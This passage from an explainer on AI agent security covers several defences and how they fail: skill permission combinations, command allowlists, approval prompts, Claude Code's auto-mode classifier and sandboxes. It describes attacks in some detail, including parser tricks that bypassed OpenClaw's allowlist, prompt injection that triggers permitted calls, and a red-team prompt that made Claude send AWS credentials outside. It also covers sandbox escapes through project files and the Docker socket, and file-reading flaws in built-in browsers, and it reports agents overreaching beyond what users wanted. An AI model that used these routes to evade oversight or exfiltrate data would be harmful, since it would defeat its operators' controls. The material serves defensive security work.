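*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common such pairs are among 1,520 skills from ClawHub, using ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. The 651 skills that contained no forbidden combination by themselves form 211,575 possible pairs, and an automatic scan flagged 22 per cent of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of 200 flagged combinations and judged that about 18 per cent were real risks, after weighting for how common each pattern was. They estimate that roughly 8,600 pairs, or 4 per cent of the total, are dangerous together. The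 other 869 skills deserve as much attention, because the scan found a forbidden combination in each of them alone. The scan relied on simple text patterns, so many of these findings are probably false alarms too.

Wang and colleagues recommend checking all installed skills together whenever the user adds one, which takes less than a millisecond. At the measured accuracy, though, about four in five of the flagged combinations would be false alarms. Their experiments also suggest that checking combinations of plugins achieves little unless the check includes what the agent can do without them. When asked directly to download and run a program, Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted at least the download in all 39 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control that varied only the installed skills, models complied most often with none installed, so the agent's built-in tools were already sufficient.

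### Borrowing another plugin's permissions

A plugin's instructions can also steer the agent into using another plugin's permissions, which is another case of the confused deputy problem. The docx skill has no permission to post data to the web, but an email skill in the same session may have it. SkillGuard checks each action against the permissions of the whole session, so under its published rules the email skill's entry could allow the upload that SkillGuard blocked when docx was the only skill in the session. Narrow constraints on the email skill's entry would reduce this risk.

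Bhardwaj's rule for chains of calls addresses the problem when one skill formally invokes another, because the platform can then identify the calling skill and apply the smaller set of permissions. When a sentence in a skill's instructions leads to an action, there is no such call, so the platform cannot identify the skill responsible.

A platform need not trace the cause if it runs each skill in a separate context, with only that skill's permissions and the data for its part of the task. The skill format has an optional setting for this, but runtimes need not support it, and a separate context does not restrict permissions unless the platform also limits the tools available there. The skills still have to exchange results, which can contain a planted sentence. Alternatively, a platform could permit an action only if every skill in the context has declared it. This would stop docx from using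 the email skill's network access, but it would also prevent the agent from emailing the finished document while docx was loaded, even if the owner had asked for it.

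## Checking individual commands: allowlists, policy rules and approval prompts

A plugin's permission to send mail usually covers every recipient, so an agent platform also has to check the details of each tool call before running it.

### From tool call to decision

After the model outputs a tool call, the platform parses it into parts that rules can refer to. For most tools these are the tool's name and arguments, and for a shell command they are the programs and their options. The platform compares the parts with its rules, then carries out the call, refuses it or asks a person to approve it.

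A small policy for the invoice agent might look like this. The platform applies the first rule that matches. The program pdftotext extracts text from PDF files.

```
allow   run pdftotext on a file in the invoices folder
allow   send mail to the accountant
ask     send mail to anyone else
refuse  everything else, including any call the platform cannot parse
```

Suppose the agent asks to run pdftotext on an electricity bill in the invoices folder. The policy allows this, so the command runs without asking the owner. The agent then tries to email the bill to an unfamiliar address, so the platform shows the owner the recipient and the attachment and waits for an answer. If nobody answers, the platform should refuse. The agent then requests a shell command that extracts the bill's text and passes it to a second program, which uploads it to a website. The policy allows the extraction, but no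 rule allows the upload, so the platform refuses the whole command.

That refusal depends on the parser identifying both programs in the command. If it parsed the second program as part of a file name, the platform would allow the upload.

### OpenClaw's command allowlist

The June 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes five modes for handling commands on the host. OpenClaw can block all commands, run only those on an allowlist, ask for approval of unlisted commands, send unlisted commands to an automatic reviewer before asking, or run everything. The usual default is to run everything, so the allowlist protects only operators who switch it on.

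An OpenClaw allowlist entry names a program and can also restrict its arguments. In a chain of commands, every part has to match an entry. If a command needs approval and OpenClaw cannot reach anyone, it refuses the command by default. An approval covers one exact command in one folder, and before running a script, OpenClaw tries to detect whether it has changed since the approval. The maintainers describe these checks as protection against accidents.

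Suwansathit and colleagues trace 77 of the 470 advisories filed by mid-April 2026 (16.4 per cent) to this check. In February it was the largest single source, with 46 of 190 advisories. These flaws affected the more cautious operators, since an installation that allows every command has no allowlist to bypass.

The maintainers fixed three of the flaws between 22 and 24 February:

- OpenClaw's parser and the shell interpreted certain line breaks inside quoted text differently, so the parser could miss a command nested inside another.
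- Some executables bundle many tools, including a shell. If a user chose to always allow one command that ran through such an executable, OpenClaw saved the permission for the whole bundle.
- OpenClaw blocked risky options of otherwise safe programs by their full names, but the programs also accepted shortened names.

Suwansathit and colleagues identify a common cause, which is that OpenClaw relied on the text of a command to predict what it would do, though the text alone is not enough to determine that. The shell rewrites a command before running it, for instance by joining lines or inserting the output of another command, and the program that receives the arguments interprets them by its own rules. OSV records a simpler case of the same problem on macOS, where an entry that gave only a program's name also matched another program with the same name in a different folder. OpenClaw fixed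 this by comparing full paths.

A list of dangerous forms can't solve the problem, because its author would have to anticipate every notation that the shell and hundreds of programs accept. The fail-safe default is to refuse any command the parser cannot interpret, so that gaps in the parser block legitimate commands instead of letting attacks through. The February repairs mostly follow this principle. OpenClaw now treats the ambiguous line breaks as a parsing failure, and it rejects options it does not recognise or that could be short for more than one name.

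However, this works only when the parser can detect that it has failed. OpenClaw parsed the commands that used bundled executables without error but got the wrong result, so the maintainers had to write a new module to identify the tool inside the bundle. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest running allowlisted commands without a shell, by passing the program and a list of arguments directly to the operating system. This would remove the mismatch over line breaks. It would not by itself fix the problems with bundled executables and shortened options, because in those cases the program itself interprets the arguments.

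Another approach is to allow only programs that can do very little. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals — advanced* lists six text filters that can run without an allowlist entry, including one that counts words. They may process only text that another command passes to them, and OpenClaw rejects any command that gives them a file name.

Interpreters such as Python are at the other extreme because they can run any code they receive. Allowing Python without restricting its arguments is therefore almost the same as allowing every command. OpenClaw has an optional setting that requires approval whenever a command contains code for an interpreter to run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June, 43 per cent of active command-line users had a rule allowing an interpreter and another 5 per cent allowed any shell command.

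The rules also need protection. Before a February fix, someone with a stolen gateway token could add programs to OpenClaw's list of approved commands through the same connection that runs commands. An optional setting still automatically approves programs that skills refer to. OpenClaw advises operators who want strict control to leave it off, since it lets a skill's author influence what the agent may run.

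### Typed tools

A typed tool accepts a fixed set of parameters, each with a defined meaning. A mail tool might have separate fields for the recipient, subject and attachment. The platform can compare the recipient with the accountant's address without interpreting a shell command, so a rule about recipients could have stopped the inbox forwarding that got past SkillGuard. This advantage disappears if a parameter can hold a small program, such as a database query, because the platform then has to interpret another language.

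Permission rules also depend on correctly identifying what each tool does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a proxy for MCP servers in which a language model sorts tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, and the user sets one rule for each category. The model classifies each tool using the name, description and parameters supplied by its developer. In a simulation where the user had forbidden a category, the proxy failed to block 14 per cent of the tools in it and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of those outside it. The test did not include deliberately misleading descriptions. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

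### AgentWall, a policy engine outside the agent

A policy engine is a program that evaluates requests against written rules. If it runs outside the agent, it still applies those rules when prompt injection changes the model's behavior. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes an open-source policy engine that works as a proxy in front of MCP servers or as an OpenClaw plugin. It intercepts each proposed action and checks the action type, target path, command pattern and destination, then allows the action, refuses it or asks the user. It also logs every decision, so the user can reconstruct what the agent tried to do.

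Aravind ran 14 tests of AgentWall's default policy on a Mac, and it made the expected decision in 13. AgentWall blocked access to SSH keys and cloud credentials, required approval for installing software with administrator rights, and allowed ordinary file access in the working folder. It also enforced a limit of 30 commands a minute and applied a new rule without a restart. Decisions took 0.198 milliseconds on average and 0.745 at most, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

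In the remaining case, AgentWall blocked a command to delete a temporary folder when it should have asked for approval. Its rule against deleting the whole disk matched any path starting with "/", which includes every full path on a Mac. The error was on the safe side, but like OpenClaw's flaws, it came from comparing text.

The test shows that the engine is fast and applies its rules to straightforward requests. It provides little evidence of how well AgentWall resists attack, because a script, not an agent, submitted the calls, and Aravind reports no attempts to disguise a forbidden command. Aravind acknowledges that protection weakens if an agent can act through a route that AgentWall does not intercept. For example, a proxy for MCP servers would not receive commands from a coding agent's built-in shell. AgentWall's policy file is in the user's home directory and changes take effect immediately,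 so operators should make sure the agent cannot edit it.

### Approval fatigue

Rules that ask a person for approval depend on that person's judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them closely.

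The approval rate alone does not show that anyone approved something harmful. If one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99 per cent of prompts. Within the same product, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. This gap is more suggestive, although plans may give people more to disagree with.

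Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, it replaced one approval prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers on their own machines may be more careful. The decline over a session is still good evidence of fatigue.

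People did much better in Yan's study, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven. Their task was easier than reviewing real permission prompts usually is, because the prompts described each action in plain language, unwanted actions were common, and the session was too short to cause much fatigue.

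Yan's participants who wrote their own rules in advance had a blocking rate about 20 percentage points lower than those who approved each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still got prompts for most decisions, and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw.

Prompts can also give users too little information to answer well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

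One remedy is to ask less often. Anthropic found that running Claude Code's commands in a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in internal use, because the agent no longer needed permission for commands that stayed within the sandbox's limits. This figure does not measure harm. People may read the remaining prompts more carefully, but Anthropic did not report whether they caught dangerous commands more often. For commands that no longer need approval, any safety benefit comes from the sandbox's limits.

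### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action. It has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August 2026. Read-only tools, edits to files inside the project and actions that match a user's narrow rules go ahead without review. Almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let dangerous commands skip review.

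The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, tuned to block when in doubt, gives a yes or no, and a slower stage reasons about only the actions the filter flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve a bad action, and the output of tools, which might contain a prompt injection. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

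When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. The classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. Its fast filter alone missed only 6.6 per cent of the real actions, but would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the ordinary calls. Anthropic therefore accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

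At a miss rate of 17 per cent, auto mode would let through 170 of every 1,000 risky actions. With a sample of only 52, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent, or 90 to 300 actions. If each attempt had an independent 17 per cent chance of passing, an agent that tried three versions of a forbidden action would succeed 43 per cent of the time. The miss rate does not measure how many risky actions occur in practice.

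In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, does not authorise overwriting the project's history. Two independent studies tested this weakness. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that deliberately left unclear what was permitted, such as which files to delete. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later used the same tasks to test a newer version and two competitors.

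| Test of auto mode | Risky actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Misses per 1,000 risky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overreach | 17% | 0.4% | 170 |
| Anthropic, artificial data theft | 5.7% | 0.4% | 57 |
| Anthropic, dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | Not measured | 110 |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous tasks | 70.3% | 31.9% | 703 |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous tasks | 54% | 37% | 542 |

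Ordinary work contains fewer ambiguous tasks, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's figures, but they show that auto mode is weak where the user's wishes are unclear. Ji and colleagues' rate rises to 81.0 per cent when it includes actions that never reached the classifier. More than a third of the agent's changes were edits to project files, which auto mode does not review, and some of these edits had the same effect as shell commands that it would have reviewed.

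In Yang and colleagues' test, OpenAI's Codex missed 93 per cent of the actions outside the permitted scope and Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 80 per cent. But 132 of the 143 such actions broke rules that nobody had given the agent or the checker, such as deleting only the user's own files. Once the researchers added the rules to the requests, the three products missed between 8 and 26 per cent of these actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules stated, none attempted a forbidden action. Stating what the agent may touch therefore seems more useful to a user than choosing a stronger checker. However, the researchers wrote complete and correct rules, which users may not manage to do.

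Anthropic later compared auto mode with the human approval it replaces. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4 per cent with auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also attacked the classifier with artificial examples. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic made changes.

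In another commissioned test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models with auto mode on. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because on average only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against the same models without it. Overall, the evidence supports Anthropic's claim that auto mode is safer than clicking through approval prompts inattentively. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

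### Permitted calls prompted by injected text

The small policy for the invoice agent allows mail to the accountant. Suppose a stranger's email contains a forged invoice and an instruction to forward it to the accountant as approved for payment. If the agent follows the instruction, its call uses the right tool and an allowed recipient, so the platform sends the message. Suwansathit and colleagues explain that the manipulation happens before the policy check, which receives an apparently legitimate call and no record of the text that prompted it. Better parsing would not help, because the platform already parsed the call correctly.

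Unlike a fixed rule, a classifier can compare the call with the owner's request. But if the owner had asked the agent to forward approved invoices, the forged one would fit that request. Auto mode's classifier would not receive the stranger's email, because Anthropic withholds tool output from it. A separate scanner examines that output and warns the agent about suspected injections, but it can also miss some.

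The malicious instruction can even come from the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt listed ordinary setup steps but also told Claude to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside server, which it did in 24 of 25 runs. A check based on the user's wishes could not detect anything unusual, because the user had supplied the instruction.

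Anthropic has since added a category of actions, including sending secrets outside, that auto mode should refuse even when the user asks for them. The classifier can still fail to recognise such an action. Anthropic concluded from the exercise that the only effective defence would have been to limit the agent's environment, by keeping the credential file out of the agent's reach and blocking the connection to the outside server.

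## Isolating execution from the host machine

A command check works only if it recognises the dangerous command, whereas a sandbox works however the command is written. If the invoice agent runs a script that tries to read its owner's SSH keys, and those keys are not in the sandbox, the script has no file to open.

Sandboxes differ mainly in what they share with the host machine. The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program can open a file or a network connection only by making a system call to the kernel, and Linux has more than 300 of these calls. If the kernel mishandles one, a program may be able to break out of any sandbox that relies on that kernel.

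### What each sandbox shares with the host

The lightest sandboxes run the program directly on the host and rely on the kernel to enforce extra rules. On macOS, Seatbelt checks each process against a profile of permitted operations. Linux divides the work among several mechanisms. Bubblewrap gives a program its own view of the file system, containing only the folders the operator included. Landlock lets a program give up access to most files before it runs anything untrusted. Seccomp blocks chosen system calls, but it cannot distinguish one file name from another, so restricting access to particular files requires another mechanism. In all these sandboxes, the program still uses the host's kernel and usually some of the host's real files.

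A container gives programs their own file system, process list and network settings. Host files are not visible inside the container unless the operator mounts the folder that holds them. But all containers on a Linux machine normally use the same kernel.

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself and makes only a restricted set of calls to the host. An attacker would have to break gVisor first and then find a flaw in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor still uses. The extra layer slows down every system call.

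A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. It shares the physical machine with the host, as well as the hypervisor (the software that keeps the two apart) and a few virtual devices, such as a disk and a network card. Amazon built Firecracker, a hypervisor for small virtual machines, with very few virtual devices so that the machines start quickly and expose less to attackers.

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format for programs. A runtime executes the program inside its own process, and the program can use only its assigned memory and the functions the runtime supplies. If the runtime supplies no function for opening files, the program cannot open one. This is close to the capabilities Hardy recommended. However, developers have to compile each program for WebAssembly, so it suits small tools better than a shell from which an agent might start any program.

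Stronger isolation generally adds more overhead, but the published figures are old and measure different things. Ethan Young and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin found in 2019 that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long under gVisor as in an ordinary container. In the same year, Abhinav Jangda and colleagues found that programs compiled to WebAssembly ran 45 to 55 per cent slower in web browsers than ordinary programs. Alexandru Agache and colleagues at Amazon reported in 2020 that a Firecracker machine started in under 125 milliseconds and had less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead. All three technologies have changed since. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the overhead of operating-system rules as minimal, with some file operations slightly slower.

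| Layer | Still shared with the host | Start-up | Overhead while running | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | Kernel and permitted files | No separate system to start | Minimal, according to Anthropic | Coding agents on a developer's machine |
| Container | Kernel and mounted folders | Container creation, without a kernel boot | Usually small | Server software, OpenClaw's optional sandbox |
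| gVisor | Part of the kernel and mounted folders | Container creation plus gVisor's own kernel | System calls at least 2.2 times slower (Young and colleagues) | Servers that run many customers' code |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | Hardware, hypervisor and virtual devices | Under 125 ms (Agache and colleagues) | Under 5 MB of extra memory (Agache and colleagues) | Hosted services |
| Full virtual machine | Hardware, hypervisor and mounted folders | Boot of a second operating system | Memory for a second operating system | Desktop agents for non-developers |
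| WebAssembly | The runtime's process and the functions it supplies | Loading of one program | 45–55% slower in browsers (Jangda and colleagues) | Single tools |

Stronger isolation does little to protect a folder that the operator has mounted. An agent in a virtual machine can still delete invoices if it has write access to their folder.

### Anthropic's three arrangements

In May 2026 Anthropic explained why it isolates three of its products in different ways. On claude.ai, Claude runs the code it writes in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. No user's machine is at risk, so the container mainly protects Anthropic's servers and isolates customers from one another. Claude has no lasting workspace and cannot access the user's own files, which limits what it can do.

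Claude Code needs access to the developer's files, shell and network to be of much use. Anthropic first relied on approval prompts, reasoning that developers can judge the risk of a shell command. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks, so Anthropic reduced the number of prompts by adding a sandbox, built on Seatbelt for macOS and bubblewrap for Linux. Commands inside the sandbox can read most of the machine's files but can write only to the project folder, and by default they cannot connect to the network. These rules add little delay, which matters in a tool that may run hundreds of short commands.

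Most users of Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, cannot evaluate a shell command, so Anthropic chose a full virtual machine as a boundary that does not depend on their judgement. The machine can access only two folders on the host: the one the user has selected and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain. Anthropic can mount a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would hold even if Claude gained full control inside the machine.

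At first, Cowork's whole agent ran inside a virtual machine. Anthropic valued this design because no program outside the virtual machine could exempt a command from isolation. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and an injected prompt or a careless approval can lead it to run a command unprotected. However, whenever Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, the user had no working agent. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main loop to the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine, a change it considers to have had minimal effect on security.

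Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, which probably weakened isolation more than the first change did. The servers were hard to audit there, broke when the machine was updated, and sometimes needed other programs on the host. A malicious local server now runs like any other software the user has installed. Administrators have to decide which servers to allow.

Anthropic also described three flaws, reported to it between mid-2025 and January 2026, in which Claude Code acted on a project's contents before asking whether the user trusted the project. In the most direct case, a repository's settings file could define a hook, a command that runs automatically at certain moments. Claude Code read the settings at start-up and ran the hook before the trust prompt appeared. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading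 or running a project's configuration.

In Cowork, files left through a network destination that Anthropic had approved, although the virtual machine's isolation was not broken. That isolation also meant that companies' security software, which watches programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack, could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

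Anthropic concludes that established components such as gVisor, seccomp and hypervisors held up, while the software it built around them failed. One company's experience cannot show that the established components are free of flaws, but it suggests that an operator should examine custom software first. Perhaps nobody outside the company has tested a custom proxy, whereas thousands of people have tested the hypervisor it runs beside.

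### Products that leave isolation off

Neither OpenClaw nor Nanobot, the small agent that Pirch and colleagues also tested, sandboxes commands by default. Nanobot supports sandboxing only on Linux, so its developers leave it off to keep behaviour consistent across Linux, Windows and macOS.

As of May 2026, Claude Code's sandbox was also off until the developer enabled it. If the sandbox could not start, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without it. This violates the principle of fail-safe defaults. The failure is easy to encounter because Ubuntu 24.04, a widely used version of Linux, blocks bubblewrap, which the sandbox uses, until an administrator adds an exception. A separate setting makes Claude Code refuse to run commands when the sandbox is unavailable, and companies that depend on the sandbox should use that setting.

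Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files follow the permission rules instead, and when Claude controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop. By default, sandboxed commands can read most of the machine, so the script from the start of this section could probably read the SSH keys, though it would need an approved network destination to send them anywhere. Developers can protect the keys by denying access to the home folder and allowing only the project within it.

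Some tools, such as Docker, don't work in the sandbox, and Anthropic suggests running Docker commands outside it. When the sandbox causes any command to fail in Claude Code, Claude may request to rerun it outside the sandbox, subject to the normal permission rules. Developers can disable this option, but then they have to resolve the failures themselves.

### Isolating single tools or the whole agent

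IronClaw and NemoClaw contain an agent like OpenClaw in different ways. IronClaw is a new implementation in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. It runs individual tools in WebAssembly, where they can access the workspace and permitted web addresses. Tools that the agent reaches through an MCP server run outside this sandbox. NemoClaw, which NVIDIA released in March 2026, puts an unmodified OpenClaw in a container. It prevents the agent from changing system programs or its own configuration, keeps credentials where the agent cannot directly access them, and filters network connections.

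Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. They started each agent from a clean virtual machine and used Linux kernel monitoring to check whether each attack had worked. They mostly kept the recommended settings, but turned on Nanobot's sandbox. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded against each agent.

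| Target of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Program files, configuration and secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Outgoing messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs and security audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
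| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing made the greatest difference to attacks on program files, configuration and secrets. All five of these attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, but at most one succeeded against each of the other three platforms. Small mistakes caused the exceptions, letting the researchers change IronClaw's configuration and extract NemoClaw's system prompt.

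NemoClaw put all users and skills in the same container without separating them from each other, so one user could read and alter another's data. IronClaw isolated individual tools but had the same problem, because all its users' conversations pass through the same agent. IronClaw's low total is also partly due to its smaller feature set, since four of the attacks targeted features it doesn't have.

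The attacks were not equally serious, so the totals are a poor ranking of the four agents. The results suggest that the two approaches have different uses. A container around the whole agent covers every program the agent starts, including those its developers forgot, and needs no changes to the agent. Isolating individual tools can keep a weather tool from reading a file that the mail tool needs, but only if every tool runs in isolation. A platform could use both, with a separate container for each user.

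### OpenClaw's Docker sandbox

Docker's default settings isolate a container reasonably well, and OpenClaw's optional sandbox originally relied entirely on them. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw passed its own sandbox settings to Docker without checking them, even though some could undo the isolation. One setting connected the container directly to the host's network, and others turned off seccomp and AppArmor, another Linux mechanism that restricts programs.

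The most dangerous setting could mount Docker's control socket, which programs use to give Docker instructions. Docker's background service usually has administrator rights on the host, so a program in the container could use the socket to start another container with access to all the host's files. OpenClaw's own tests contained an example of this mount, and the software accepted it.

OpenClaw's developers had assumed that only the operator would write these settings, but anyone who tampered with the configuration file could also change them. A malicious plugin or an agent with access to the configuration could do the same, and so weaken the sandbox that was supposed to contain it.

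The fix added 691 lines of code and removed 6. A new 208-line module checks the settings before OpenClaw passes them to Docker. It rejects mounts of certain system folders, the control socket, or any folder containing them, and it follows symbolic links (files that point to another location) so a link cannot disguise a forbidden folder. Suwansathit and colleagues take the line count as a sign that the original isolation came from Docker's defaults, not OpenClaw. Line counts are a crude measure, but the six removed lines support this reading because there was almost no earlier check to replace.

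The module blocks only the folders on a list, so it allows any folder the list omits. In the version that Suwansathit and colleagues reproduce, the list includes the administrator's home folder but not those of ordinary users, where SSH keys and browser data are normally stored. It would be safer to allow only the agent's workspace and any folders the operator adds from somewhere the agent cannot access.

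By mid-April 2026, researchers had filed 39 advisories about the container boundary, up from 17 in February. Two were critical and 14 were high-severity. Besides Docker's settings, the advisories concerned access to files outside the workspace and, in one case, a viewer for the sandbox's graphical desktop that required no login, so anyone who could reach it over the network could control the sandbox.

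### Programs outside the sandbox that trust the agent's files

A coding agent needs to write to the project folder, but programs outside the sandbox also read that folder, and some run what they find there. For example, the code editor may start the project's Python interpreter to check its version, or run a task defined in the project's settings. An agent that can write these files can indirectly run commands on the host.

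The security company Pillar found seven problems in four coding tools, most of which worked this way. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (July 2026), Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel attribute the problems to four causes: sandbox rules that listed only what to forbid, project configuration that is really code, commands approved by name alone, and background services outside the sandbox.

| Product | What went wrong | Response |
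|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Its Python extension ran an interpreter that the agent had changed | Fixed, with an advisory |
| Cursor | Its Git integration ran a program named in repository settings that the agent had written | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | It ran a hook from a settings file in the project | Fixed in version 3.0.0, with a CVE number |
| Codex CLI | It approved a Git command by name, although its options could make it do more than read | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a reward for a high-severity flaw |
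| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could give instructions to Docker's background service | Marked as fixed, with one advisory |
| Antigravity | The editor later ran a task file that the agent had written | Accepted as valid, but downgraded |
| Antigravity | Its Seatbelt profile allowed everything it did not forbid, including ways to run programs outside | Accepted as valid, but downgraded |

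The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors issued patches and that Google downgraded the two findings about its products. The count is confusing because Google makes both Antigravity and Gemini CLI. Cohen and colleagues link only one advisory for the Docker problem, so it is unclear when each of the three products was fixed.

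Google downgraded the Antigravity findings because an attacker would first have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a repository with a planted instruction. That requirement makes an attack less likely, but it is a weak reason to tolerate a hole in a sandbox. The sandbox is meant for cases where a planted instruction has already worked, and developers routinely open repositories written by strangers.

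A stronger sandbox would not by itself have stopped the four attacks that worked through project files. If Cursor's agent had run in a virtual machine with the project folder mounted, the altered interpreter would still have appeared on the host, and the extension could still have run it. The fix has to cover the program that reads the file. Cohen and colleagues recommend running such programs under the same restrictions as the agent, and requiring approval when an agent creates or changes a file that can start a program. They also suggest recording whether a person or an agent wrote each file, an idea that is also the basis of a product Pillar sells. This record would help an editor treat the two kinds of file differently, although a file that a person copied from an unfamiliar repository may be just as dangerous.

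The Docker problem has a simpler remedy, which is to keep the control socket out of the agent's reach. Anthropic's documentation gives the same warning about Claude Code. An agent that needs Docker can have its own copy inside a virtual machine, with no connection to the host's copy.

### Browsers built into coding tools

Many coding tools now include a browser so the agent can preview a web application or read documentation. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security published flaws in five of these browsers under the name EMBRACE. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) explains that an ordinary browser enforces three rules: a web page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser decides what the address bar shows. Each vendor had relaxed its browser's restrictions to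 make the browser more useful to the agent, which broke one of these rules in each product.

The most serious flaws, in Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, let a web page stored in a project read files anywhere on the computer and send them to an attacker. Codex did not check which files a local page could read. VS Code and Claude Desktop limited the page to its project folder but did not apply the limit to web workers, which are scripts that a page runs in the background. On the researchers' own machine, the attack collected SSH keys, access tokens and private documents.

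The user had to click one link. In the researchers' scenario, a developer asks the agent to set up an unfamiliar project by following the project's instructions, and the agent offers a link to a page in the project. The developer has little reason to suspect a link from the agent.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, lists the vendors' responses as of 30 October.

| Product | Consequence of the flaw | Reported | Response by 30 October |
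|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | A local page could read any file | 27 July | No reply to the researchers; OpenAI told The Register it was working on a fix |
| VS Code | A local page could read any file | 10 September | Microsoft rejected the report; no fix |
| Claude Desktop | A local page could read any file | 23 July | Anthropic rejected the report but accepted a matching one from another company; no fix announced |
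| Cursor | A web page could get the agent to run a program | 10 September | Fixed on 1 October, without an advisory |
| GitHub Copilot | A web page could display a false address | Fixed before the researchers reported it | Fixed on 13 October in version 1.1.29 |

Microsoft rejected the report because VS Code asks users whether they trust a project before enabling its features. A trusted project can run code in other ways, so the flaw may give the project's author less extra power than it first seems. But VS Code is meant to confine a local page to the project folder, and a web worker bypasses that limit. The trust prompt is also a poor safeguard if users have to accept it to work. Gal Weizman of Forever Security told Zorz that everyone does accept it, because an agent is unusable in an untrusted project, and that the prompt "provides zero protection to the user". His company sells monitoring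 for AI agents, but his criticism matches the evidence on approval fatigue.

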